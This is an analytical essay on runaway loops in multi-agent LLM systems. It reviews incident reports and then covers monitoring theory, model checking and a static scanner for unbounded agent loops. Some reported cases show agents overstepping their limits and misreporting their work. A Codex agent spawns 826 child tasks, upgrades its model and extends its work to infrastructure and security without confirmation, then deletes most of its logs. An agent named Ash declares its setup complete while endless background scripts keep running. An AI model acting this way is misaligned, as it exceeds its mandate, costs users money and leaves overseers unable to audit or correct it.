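| 1 | Ash should keep checking its files until nothing had changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| 2 | Ash should write the time of each check into a file and monitor that same file | Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete |
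| 3 | Ash and Flux should compare notes on their projects | Flux took its own messages for those of a second Flux, then sorted out the confusion after about six minutes |
| 4 | Ash and Flux should relay each other's messages | The exchange ended after about an hour |

None of the four attempts produced an endless conversation, but in the second, endless activity continued outside the conversation. Flux, too, set up a background job during the relay to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A monitor that watched only the chat would have recorded Ash's setup as finished while two scripts kept running on the server.

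The experiment grew out of a false alarm. The agents' owner had earlier watched messages arrive as the agents replied back and forth, mistook the exchange for a runaway loop, panicked, and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The best-known of these cases is a story about a $47,000 bill. In it, a company used four agents to research market data, and two of them exchanged messages for eleven days before anyone intervened. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* is a digest of the original first-person post. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack and warns that the story is also a sales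 pitch. GetOnStack was developing a platform with built-in spending and loop limits, which the system in the story lacked.

Retellings of the story differ on what the agents were doing. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes the loop as a series of handovers, while *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* (Anhaia) describes it as a dispute between an analyzer and a verifier.

| Account | What the two agents did | How the team found out |
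|---|---|---|
| ZenML | One asked for help, and the other asked it to clarify | The team identified the loop in week 4 |
| RapidFlow Automation | They asked each other questions | The team checked a dashboard |
| Anhaia | The analyzer asked for clarification and confirmation, and the verifier kept requesting changes | The monthly invoice arrived |
| tianpan.co | Each passed the same conversation to the other as the right place for it | Not stated |

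Only Anhaia's version is a generator–verifier loop, and he points out that the original post mentions only "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a framework for building agents). The roles come from a later Tech Startups article. Anhaia adds, without giving a source, that the verifier kept asking the analyzer to clarify "section 3.2". His claim that a simple check for duplicate requests would have caught the loop in the second round depends on that detail.

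The weekly costs also fall short of the reported total. ZenML and Anhaia both give $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, a little over half of it. Other expenses may account for the rest, but neither writer lists any. If the eleven-day loop ended with the shutdown at the end of week 4, it began in the middle of week 3, yet the bill had already risen sevenfold between weeks 1 and 2. Something else, perhaps more users, must then have caused that earlier increase. The story may well be true in outline, but it can't support any conclusion that depends on the exact sum or on what the agents wrote to each other.

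### Reviews that lead to more work

A much smaller case comes closer to endless rejection. In *The Hidden Cost of AI Agents*, a discussion among developers, one participant describes an agent that kept reviewing its finished task, finding possible improvements and redoing the task until it had used up its token budget. As in Stroganov's experiment, one agent both produced and judged the work. The participant puts the cost at $287 but doesn't say in the thread how long the run lasted or who noticed. The evidence is a short comment that links to a longer story, so it is about as thin as Ben's.

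Automatic review was also part of a much larger failure at OpenAI. In late June 2026, Codex users found that a single message could exhaust their whole usage allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) dates the first reports to 25 June. The head of the Codex product at first suspected that a system for preventing abuse had wrongly flagged accounts. On 30 June, OpenAI reported that several faults had combined: automatic code review ran too often, the agent split tasks into unnecessary subtasks, and failed jobs kept retrying in the background. OpenAI rolled back the changes responsible and reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

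Users noticed this failure first. The usage display attributed the reviewer's background traffic to other models, so users looking for the cause could easily blame the wrong one. Developers coined the term "ghost quota" for the allowance used up by failed and retried tasks that produced nothing. Huxiu gives no total cost and does not report that the reviewer kept sending work back. The case therefore shows that a reviewer can waste a great deal by running too often, but not that this one was stuck in a retry loop with a generator.

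### Agents that create more agents

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex user who, on 10 July 2026, asked for a check of the user interface of one part of a product. The agent created 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra, without needing the user's confirmation for either step. The work spread from the interface to server infrastructure, login systems, security audits and release preparations. The estimated cost was $78,000, or about $94 per child task. The user had no spending limit in place and received no alert. Cross doesn't say how long the run lasted, how the user noticed or what stopped it.

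The agent also deleted most of its own logs. Only metadata survives for about 2,550 conversation threads, so nobody can reconstruct why the agent made each decision. The surviving numbers are hard to reconcile. One cluster of 104 child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if that cluster accounted for the entire $78,000, the price would be 53 cents per million tokens, with nothing left for the other 722 tasks. The token count probably includes text that the model reread at a discount or that was counted more than once. Cross dates the public disclosure to 26 September but links to no original statement. No first-hand account seems to be available, so the case rests on a single news article.

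*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, 2026) is a first-hand report of a single prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that ran for 23 hours and used 3,567,236,645 tokens. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of them, about two thirds. Such a large total doesn't mean that the agents were stuck, because 22 agents doing useful work for a day would also use a lot of tokens.

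Runaway delegation can occur without any rejections. A limit of five failed attempts per task might never have stopped the July agent, because each new task would have restarted the count.

### An older case from Wikipedia

Programs were undoing each other's work long before language models. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) studied the bots that maintained Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. The bots followed fixed rules, and the different volunteers who wrote them did not always coordinate. On the English edition, bots reverted another bot 105 times on average over the ten years, compared with an average of 3 for humans. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, so monitoring for rapid exchanges would have missed the pattern.

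Geiger and Halfaker soon repeated the analysis and disputed its interpretation. They found that most of the reverts were routine maintenance. For example, when people rename a page, a bot has to update the links that redirect to it, which can undo another bot's earlier, correct edit. Two programs that repeatedly reverse each other may therefore just be responding to outside changes. The billing agent, by contrast, kept reversing itself although nothing outside had changed.

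### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of repetition | How long | Cost | Who noticed | What stopped it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | One agent, failing step | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Retelling of Mandiant's report by Churchill |
| Address from a PDF | One agent, failing step | Not stated | $2,400 | Not stated | Not stated | Promotional post by Ben |
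| Codex goal mode | One agent, constant checking | A weekly limit in a day | Half of all input tokens in the archive | The developers | Not stated | Own logs of Relux Works |
| Email replies | One agent, repeated answers | Not stated | Not stated | The researchers | New instructions | First-hand, Shapira and colleagues |
| Ash and Flux | Two agents, relay | About an hour | Not stated | The researchers | The agents | First-hand, Shapira and colleagues |
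| Market research | Two agents, roles disputed | 11 days | $47,000, of which weekly figures cover $25,658 | The team | The team shut it down | Promotional original, conflicting retellings |
| Self-review | One agent in both roles | Not stated | $287 | Not stated | The token budget | Comment in *The Hidden Cost of AI Agents* |
| Codex, June 2026 | Excess reviews, subtasks and retries | Several days | No total | Users | OpenAI rolled back changes | News report by Huxiu |
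| Codex, July 2026 | Delegation, 826 child tasks | Not stated | About $78,000 | Not stated | Not stated | News report by Cross |
| Claude Code | Delegation, 22 helpers | 23 hours | 3.57 billion tokens | Not stated | Not stated | First-hand, rulestack |

In every account that identifies who noticed the loop, a person found it by looking at the agents' behaviour, the usage figures or the bill. No account describes an alarm that went off in time, or a system that detected an unresolved case and passed it to a human. That doesn't show that such safeguards are rare or ineffective, because a loop that is stopped after a few rounds rarely gets written about.

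Cost distorts the sample in the same way. A loop that wastes forty dollars on a cheap model, or runs on a company's own hardware without producing an invoice, may go unnoticed. A loop under a flat-rate subscription shows up only if it exhausts the allowance. Larger collections don't solve the problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but such a count includes only cases with visible damage, and Cyera sells AI security products. Several people who published the cases above were also promoting a remedy.

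No one reports how many agent runs ended normally over the same period, so these cases can't give a failure rate. They also can't show how often a verifier endlessly rejects a generator's output, because the verifier in the only expensive example appears only in a later retelling.

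## Can a monitor know that a loop will never end?

In the documented incidents, people discovered the runaway agents on their own, sometimes only when they saw the bill. An ideal monitor (a program that watches the loop from outside) would raise an alarm as soon as the loop could no longer end, and never before. Two results in computer science rule out such a monitor in general, but both depend on assumptions that some loops don't meet.

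### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. It would run forever if the answer was "finishes" and stop at once if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

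The result also applies to generator–verifier loops. For any program $P$, we can build a loop in which the generator runs $P$ for $t$ steps in round $t$ and submits the outcome, and the verifier accepts if $P$ has finished. This loop ends if and only if $P$ does, so a monitor that could always tell whether such a loop will end would solve the halting problem, which is impossible even with the agents' complete code.

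*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, similarly concludes that predicting an agent's final state is equivalent to the halting problem because, according to research it cites, agents with external memory and recursive tool use can carry out any computation. The survey asserts this equivalence without proving it.

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The proof also rules out only a method that works for every program, so a monitor may still be right about many particular loops. For example, anyone who reads the billing agent's two rounding tests can see that no code will pass both.

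### What a record of the loop can settle

The other negative result is that a monitor that sees only the record of what has happened so far cannot determine that a loop will never succeed. This follows from Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness.

This applies even to the billing agent, because the definition allows a record to continue with any sequence of states, including ones the program could never produce. A monitor that has only the record therefore cannot rule out a later round in which all forty tests pass. It may be able to if it also has information about how the system moves from one state to the next.

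Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work with a logic that gives a record one of three verdicts. For a finite record $t$ and a requirement $\varphi$,

$$[t \models_3 \varphi] = \begin{cases} \mathsf{T} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } t \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \mathsf{F} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } t \text{ violates } \varphi \\ ? & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

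Applied to a generator–verifier loop, the logic gives these results:

| Requirement | Can a record confirm it? | Can a record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system never releases work that the verifier rejected | No | Yes, once it happens |
| This case is eventually accepted or escalated | Yes, once it happens | No |
| Every case in an endless stream is eventually accepted or escalated | No | No |

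The requirement in the last row has the same form as "someone must eventually acknowledge every request." Whatever has been recorded so far, a new case could open and stay open forever, which would violate the requirement, or every case could be resolved promptly, which would satisfy it. The verdict is therefore always "?", and Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for such a property. That is true if the monitor must give a definite verdict, but a list of open cases sorted by age would still help the people responsible for them.

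### When a repeated state is proof

Suppose the monitor does know how the system moves. If the system is deterministic, its present state $s_t$ fixes the next one, so $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$ for some fixed rule $f$. If the same state occurs at steps $i$ and $j$, the steps that follow must also match:

$$s_i = s_j \;\Rightarrow\; s_{i+k} = s_{j+k} \quad \text{for every } k \geq 0.$$

The system will then repeat the steps between $i$ and $j$ forever. If those steps include no acceptance or escalation, neither will ever happen. A system with $N$ possible states must either stop or repeat a state within $N$ steps, so a monitor that runs long enough can always determine whether the loop will end. The halting problem is therefore solvable in principle for systems with finite memory.

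Suppose the billing agent follows a fixed rule and looks only at the current code and the failing test. If both are the same after round 3 as they were after round 1, that repetition proves the loop is endless, so the monitor could justifiably raise an alarm then.

In a system with a finite number of states, an endless failure can always take the form of an opening sequence of states that leads into a loop, which Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) describe as a lasso. If the system can take different steps from the same state, though, a repeated state shows only that it can loop forever, because it might take a different step next time.

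The proof also requires the *full* state, meaning everything that can influence a later step, including the agents' memory, the files they use and any outside data. Practical checks usually compare only part of it. One method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* computes a short fingerprint of the last few actions and their results, then looks for the same fingerprint among recent steps. An agent that asks a build server for its status and gets "still building" ten times would trigger this check, although the build may be about to finish. The fingerprint doesn't include the build's progress on the server.

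### Why the proof fails for language models

A language model's input normally includes the conversation so far, which grows with every round. When the billing agent goes back to rounding up in round 3, its code is the same as in round 1, but its input now contains two rejections, so the full state has not repeated. This difference can matter because a model whose input shows its own edits alternating might report the contradiction.

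If the control program limits the history, the number of states is finite again but still enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input length of 200,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, so the guarantee that some state must eventually repeat is of no practical use. A repeat may still come early if each round starts with only the current work and the latest verdict, but that design also removes the history the generator could use to detect that it is repeating itself.

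Random sampling also invalidates the inference. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, so the same input can produce different outputs, as happened with many of the abstracts in Wu and colleagues' experiment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, also notes that this randomness violates the assumptions of classical verification.

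When a model samples its outputs, a repeated state shows only that the loop has the same chance of escaping as before. If that chance is $p$ at each return, the probability that the loop is still running after $n$ returns is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$, this is about 37% after 100 returns and 5% after 300, and the loop eventually ends with probability 1. If $p$ is zero, the loop never ends. A record of 300 returns makes a large $p$ unlikely, but no number of returns can show that $p$ is exactly zero.

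The growing history can also change the odds. A generator that sees its own failed attempts piling up might become less likely to try something different. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of escape in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, which gives 25% in round 1, 11% in round 2 and 6% in round 3. The probability of never escaping is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

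Half of these loops would run forever, even though each has a real chance of ending in every round. A developer therefore can't conclude that a loop will end just because the model could always do something else.

One response is to state the requirement as a probability, for example that at least 99% of cases reach acceptance or escalation within ten rounds. Dantas and colleagues include a temporal logic for such statements among the ways to specify an agent's behaviour. But proving such a statement requires knowing the probabilities for a particular model on a particular task, and these could change with each new model version.

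### How Spin finds loops without progress

A model checker examines a description of the loop instead of a running loop. The developer lists the states and the possible moves between them, and the tool explores them systematically. Spin, a widely used model checker, reads descriptions written in Promela. When a description leaves a choice open, Spin follows every option, as *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) explains. The developer can therefore specify that a verifier may accept or reject without knowing the odds of either.

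To look for livelock, the developer labels the states that count as progress. According to the manual page for Spin's *progress* label, the label is a claim that every infinite run visits such states infinitely often. Spin then searches for runs that break the claim, which it expresses as

$$\Diamond\Box\,\text{np},$$

where "np" is true whenever the system is outside every labelled state. In words, the run eventually leaves the progress states and never returns to one. The part that repeats is a non-progress cycle.

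Gerard Holzmann, who created Spin, describes the search in *Protocol Validation*, a chapter of a 1991 textbook. A simple search that explored from the starting state and turned back at every progress state would find only cycles that avoid progress, but it would miss those the system can reach only by passing through a progress state.

Holzmann searches two copies of the state graph. The first copy contains every move and is used only to reach every state where a cycle might begin. From any state in the first copy, the search can jump to the same state in the second, but it can't jump back. The second copy has no moves out of progress states, so a cycle found there can't contain one. Holzmann proves that if any non-progress cycle exists, the search finds at least one. Using two copies roughly doubles the time and memory needed.

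The billing example needs only six states:

| State | Situation | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | The code rounds half-cents up, and the tests are about to run | B |
| B | The "round down" test has failed, and the generator is about to edit | C |
| C | The code rounds half-cents down, and the tests are about to run | D |
| D | The "round up" test has failed, and the generator is about to edit | A |
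| Accepted (progress) | All forty tests have passed | none |
| Escalated (progress) | A person has the case | none |

In the first copy, the search moves from A through B and C to D. When it jumps to the second copy at A, it goes through B, C and D and returns to A. This cycle contains no progress state, so Spin reports an error and saves the path, which the developer can replay step by step.

The result depends on the labels. Suppose the developer counts repairing a failing test as progress and labels states A and C, where the generator has just made such a repair. Every cycle then passes through a labelled state, so Spin reports no error. Labelling these states is the same mistake as measuring the billing agent's progress by the number of tests it has repaired.

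If Spin finds no endless loop, that result also applies only to the description, and only if the search was complete. By default, Spin stops following any path after 10,000 steps, so it can miss a deeper cycle unless the developer raises the limit. Writing the description takes work too. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that an eight-step email-sorting workflow needed about 60 lines of Promela, written by hand.

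Agent protocols can be small enough for a model checker to explore every reachable state. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write coordination protocols for 48 tasks and repair them until the model checker TLC found no violation. TLC explored between 30 and 7.7 million states per protocol and finished each within a minute. Retry loops made the search harder, and TLC ran out of time in five of the 29 repair attempts, all on difficult tasks with retries and open choices. Lowering the limit on queued messages or simplifying the description of the retries resolved the problem.

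In a comparison on 15 tasks, checked protocols reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. But Xia and colleagues checked only for deadlock and other safety violations. They did not check liveness because "a reviewer may reject indefinitely" in a valid protocol, so requiring termination would rule out correct designs.

Their reason is good if the requirement is that the reviewer must eventually approve. It is weaker if the requirement is that every case must eventually be accepted *or* escalated, which allows any number of rejections as long as a person eventually receives the case. A description of an uncapped generator–verifier loop will almost always contain a non-progress cycle, since nothing in it prevents another rejection. Finding that cycle tells the developer that the protocol permits an endless loop, but not whether a particular running case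 is in one.

### What fairness assumptions add

Suppose the developer lets the generator either edit the code or hand the case to a person in states B and D. Spin still reports the cycle through A, B, C and D, because the generator can still choose to edit every time.

The developer might object that no real agent would ignore the exit forever. A strong fairness assumption formalizes this objection by requiring that the agent eventually choose any option that is available again and again. Under that assumption, the endless cycle is not a possible run, so the escalation requirement holds.

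The proof then holds only if the assumption does, and a language model is not guaranteed to satisfy it. In Stroganov's longest run, GPT-4o could have declared itself finished at any of 101 versions but never did. In *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019), van Glabbeek argues for proving liveness without assuming fairness, using weaker assumptions that are easier to defend.

The weakest of these assumptions is progress, which here means only that a system that can act eventually will. In his example, a person with a croissant will eventually eat it only if we rule out the possibility that nothing ever happens. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) write in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* that no interesting liveness property holds without a progress assumption, although many proofs rely on one without stating it.

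Justness is a stronger assumption than progress and a weaker one than fairness. Roughly, it says that if a component can act without anything from the others, it eventually does, however busy they are. We need fairness to guarantee escalation if it is one of the generator's own options, but justness is enough if a separate program can escalate a case without the agents' cooperation. We then only need to assume that this program keeps running.

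Spin has a switch for weak fairness, the assumption that a process that is continuously able to take a step will eventually take one. The switch would remove the endless cycle from the design with a separate escalator. It would not remove the cycle from the other design, because the generator there is already taking steps but never takes the one that leads to a person.

### Detecting that all work has ceased

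An orchestrator that hands out tasks must also detect when all work has finished, and mistakes here are common. In six of Xia and colleagues' cases, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages while another agent was still retrying, so the extra message from the retry was never received.

A set of agents has finished when all of them are idle and no message is in transit between them. Asking each agent in turn isn't enough to establish this. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a sender that reports an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and a receiver that reports an empty inbox just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true when made, but the agents still have work to do.

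*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) solves this problem for work that spreads from a single starting point. Each recipient must eventually return one acknowledgement, called a signal, for each message it receives. For each agent, let $C$ be the number of acknowledgements it has yet to send and $D$ the number it has yet to receive. An agent with $C = D = 0$ is neutral, meaning it currently has no part in the work.

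A message to a neutral agent draws it into the work, and the sender becomes its parent. The agent can acknowledge later messages whenever it likes, but it must keep back the acknowledgement it owes its parent until it has nothing more to send and $D = 0$. An agent may therefore send an acknowledgement only if

$$C > 1 \quad \text{or} \quad (C = 1 \text{ and } D = 0),$$

and it must keep $C$ above zero as long as it still has messages to send. The links from parents to children form a tree with the orchestrator at its root. Agents join when work reaches them and leave when they and everyone below them are done.

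In the following example, an orchestrator gives a task to a generator, which sends drafts to a verifier. The verifier rejects the first draft, then accepts the second and saves it to a shared folder. The last three columns count unacknowledged messages.

| Step | Event | Orchestrator to generator | Generator to verifier | Verifier to generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator sends the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
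| 2 | The generator sends draft 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The verifier sends its objections | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The generator acknowledges the objections | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | The verifier acknowledges draft 1 and becomes neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | The generator sends draft 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | The verifier saves draft 2, acknowledges it and becomes neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | The generator acknowledges the task and becomes neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

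After step 5, the generator isn't waiting for any acknowledgements, but it still has a revision to send, so it withholds its own acknowledgement to the orchestrator. At step 8, it has no revisions left to send, so it sends that acknowledgement. The orchestrator's own count then falls to zero, and it can conclude that all work has stopped.

Dijkstra and Scholten proved that if the orchestrator is neutral, the work has ended, and that once the work ends, the orchestrator becomes neutral after a bounded number of steps. The first result holds because any agent still involved would be connected to the orchestrator through a chain of unacknowledged messages. For the second, each acknowledgement sent after the work ends lowers the sum of all the $C$ values, which can't fall below zero, so the acknowledgements must stop. When they do, the sending rule leaves every agent with $C \leq D$. Each unacknowledged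 message counts once in the $C$ values and once in the $D$ values, so the two totals are equal and $C = D$ for every agent. The orchestrator never has to acknowledge a message, so its $C$ is zero, and therefore its $D$ is zero.

The proof assumes that each agent sends only a finite number of messages, and a livelocked pair violates this assumption. If the verifier rejects every draft, steps 2 to 5 repeat forever. The orchestrator's count is 1 in round 5 and still 1 in round 500, as it would be during a long, productive job. The algorithm never reports anything for this pair, though it also never gives a false report. A model call that never returns has the same effect, because the waiting agent never sends its acknowledgement.

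Deadlock is easier to detect than an endless loop because deadlocked agents stop sending messages. In *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes*, Misra and Chandy adapted the scheme to detect either termination or deadlock.

The signal doesn't show whether the work succeeded. It also arrives if the generator gives up after a rejection and sends nothing more. It doesn't cover activity outside the agents' messages, either. Zhu and Wang point out that every process can be idle while a scheduled job is still waiting to run. Similarly, Ash left two background scripts behind after announcing that its setup was complete. Zhu and Wang's protocol checks whether a withdrawn permission can still have any effect. It can return "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and it never treats a timeout as proof that everything has stopped.

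*VERDICT* (2026), a multi-agent system that verifies programs, shows how to ensure that the signal arrives. Its orchestrator stops when every agent is idle or has terminated and no events are waiting. Each agent has a limited number of work cycles, and each round of work has a time limit, so the agents can't keep creating work for one another forever. An agent succeeds, or converges, only if it ends up idle, has met all its obligations and has no events waiting. An agent that uses up its cycles has terminated without converging, and a person may need to look at its work.

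### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

A monitor can avoid most of these difficulties if the requirement includes a deadline. For each case $c$ and a limit $k$,

$$\Box\big(\text{submitted}(c) \rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq k}(\text{accepted}(c) \lor \text{escalated}(c))\big),$$

which means that acceptance or escalation follows within $k$ units of the submission. The monitor starts counting when the case arrives and raises an alarm if the count passes $k$ with the case still open. It doesn't need to compare states, estimate probabilities or understand the work.

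The requirement is now a safety property, and any case still open after the deadline permanently violates it. The verdict on each case stays at "?" only until the case closes or the deadline passes, so every case eventually gets a definite verdict.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that such a requirement behaves much like a safety property because time keeps moving forward. A count of rounds, however, can stop increasing. If a model call hangs in round 4, the loop never reaches a ten-round limit. The two agents that kept handing each other the missing password would not have reached it either, because they never completed a round. A limit in hours catches both cases if the clock runs outside the agents.

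A monitor still needs that clock even when there are proofs about the agent protocol. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language whose workflows are free of deadlock by construction, but it doesn't cover model calls that never return. It leaves those for future work and expects timeouts to be essential for handling them.

A deadline alarm shows only that a loop is late, not that it is stuck. A ten-round limit still lets the billing agent waste ten rounds, and it also stops some loops that would have succeeded. If each round of a productive loop has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the probability of ten rejections in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A longer deadline lets more of these loops finish, but it also lets every stuck loop run longer.

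A late case hasn't necessarily failed, so the alarm shouldn't mark the work as wrong or impossible. But when the alarm goes off, the requirement has already been broken and no person has the case yet. To meet the requirement, the system has to start the escalation early enough to complete it before the deadline.

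## Can an unbounded loop be found before the program runs?

A deadline stops a loop only if a developer has attached it to the code that repeats. Static analysis, the examination of code without running it, can look for a deadline or other limit that would force the loop to end whatever the agents do. This is simpler than determining whether a loop will end, which is impossible in general because of the halting problem.

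### How IAL-Scan reads a program

Xinyi Hou and three colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for unbounded loops before a program runs, and present it in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", their term for a path in the code that can keep triggering models, tools or other agents with no effective limit.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common set of facts, because agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, express the same behaviour in different ways, and a project's code often doesn't call the next step directly. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and let the framework call it later. IAL-Scan contains descriptions of eight frameworks, so it can identify which lines call a model, which add to the message history, and which configuration entries limit the number of turns.

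It builds a graph from these facts. The nodes are loops, costly calls, stored data that grows, and the functions or workflows that contain them. An arrow joins two nodes if the first can call, lead to or restart the second. The tool then looks for groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other, because execution can repeat within them. It checks exits and limits only after this search. It also drops harmless cycles, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

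The last step is to check bound coverage, meaning whether a limit applies to the whole path that repeats. Suppose the billing agent may make at most 20 tool calls per attempt. Each rejection starts a new attempt with a new allowance of 20, so the limit doesn't restrict the number of attempts. A simple search for the word "limit" would pass this program, but IAL-Scan would flag it because it counts a limit only if it constrains the path that repeats. When Hou and colleagues switched this check off, the tool found 60 of the 68 faults they had confirmed and raised ten false alarms instead of six.

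GPT-5.5 then reviews the doubtful cases. It can suggest removing a candidate from the list but can't add one.

### An exit is not a bound

One of the faults is in the bisheng project, in code that calls models from the company Moonshot. The code repeats the call as long as the model's reply contains another tool call. When the tool call is a web search, the code adds the exchange to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, but nothing guarantees that the model will produce such a reply.

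*LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a model's choice of next step is sampled like the rest of its output, so only a loop written in ordinary code is guaranteed to run $n$ times.

The same distinction applies when the verifier is an ordinary program. "Stop when all forty tests pass" is an exit, but the billing agent can't reach it without cheating. A rule such as "stop after ten rounds" does bound the loop, as long as nothing resets the count. IAL-Scan therefore records what decides whether each loop continues, which may be a model's output, a tool's result, an error, outside data or a fixed rule.

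### Two loops in published code

LiteRAG's planner asks a model for a plan using two nested loops. The inner loop repeats the request until a parser can read the reply. The outer loop repeats the whole process if the program rejects the plan. The code discards the parser's errors and has no limit on attempts, time or tokens, so the planner will keep sending requests as long as the model keeps producing unreadable or unacceptable plans.

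This is a small generator–verifier loop in which the verifier is a parser followed by a check of the plan. Limits need to cover every loop, because if a developer limited only the inner one to five attempts, each rejected plan would start another five, and the outer loop could still run forever.

The second case is a customer service assistant that NVIDIA built on LangGraph, a framework for laying out an agent's steps as a graph. The assistant calls a model inside a loop that has no end condition of its own. If the reply contains a tool call or usable text, the function returns it. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again.

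Each empty reply adds another reminder, so the requests grow longer. If a reminder takes ten tokens, the thousandth request contains almost 10,000 tokens of reminders, and the first thousand requests contain about five million in total. The model also processes the rest of the conversation again with each request.

LangGraph limits the number of steps through the graph, and its publisher, LangChain, advises developers who hit the limit unexpectedly to look for a cycle. But the assistant's loop appears to run inside a single step, so repeated empty replies from the model would not increase LangGraph's step count.

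According to NVIDIA's *ai virtual assistant for customer service*, the company shares the code "as is", as a reference architecture for developers to build on. Those developers could copy the loop with the rest of the code.

### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects containing 33 million lines of Python. Its code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and a GPT-5.5 review cut these to 74 reports. Two researchers then examined each report independently, and the team confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

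| Pattern | Faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

The retry and evaluator patterns are the closest to endless rejection and together account for 22 faults. But the categories don't separate verifier agents from parsers and failing tools, so the number of generator–verifier loops is unknown.

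The chats without a turn limit probably result from a default setting. In Microsoft's source code for round-robin group chats in its AutoGen framework, the termination condition is optional and defaults to none. If a developer doesn't set one, the chat "will run indefinitely", according to a comment in the code.

All six false alarms involved real cycles with limits that the tool failed to recognise. In one, the framework stopped the agent after three iterations by default. In another, the limit combined a retry budget with timeouts.

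The researchers also gave the 264 projects with candidates to two general reviewers based on GPT-5.5. Codex worked through each project as a coding agent, while GPT-5.5 alone received the Python files one at a time.

| Reviewer | Alerts | Confirmed faults found, of 68 | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| Codex | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
| GPT-5.5, file by file | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

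The comparison favours IAL-Scan in two ways. The 68 faults are ones IAL-Scan itself had found, so it could not have missed any. The other reviewers also worked under tight limits. Codex had three minutes per project and ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. The bare model was given at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file, which makes it hard to detect a loop that spans several files.

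Even so, both reviewers raised many false alarms. When the researchers checked 239 places that only these reviewers had flagged, they confirmed seven faults. Most of the rest were tutorials, loops that wait for a person to type, or workflows with a working limit. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports a related weakness on C programs. Models often predicted correctly whether a program would end, but when they predicted it would not, they frequently failed to produce a valid description of the endless path. Without such a description, someone has to check each alert by hand.

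The seven faults are the ones IAL-Scan is known to have missed. They mainly involved LangGraph cycles, hand-written tool-call loops, orchestration code at the edge of a framework, and agent conversations without an effective limit. Together with the 68 faults the tool found, they make 75, so it found at most 91% of the faults in these 264 projects. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed faults.

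The review's results also vary from run to run. The code analysis gave the same 340 candidates in three runs, but 68, 64 and 60 confirmed faults remained after GPT-5.5's review. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, 41 remained. A developer who cares more about not missing faults could skip the review and read all the candidates, which include about four harmless loops for each real fault.

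### Why 47 projects is not a rate of stuck loops

The 47 projects with missing limits are 0.7% of those scanned. The tool doesn't detect stuck runs, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how common endless loops are. The researchers confirmed each fault by reading the code. NVIDIA's assistant might always get a usable reply on the first or second try and never loop for long.

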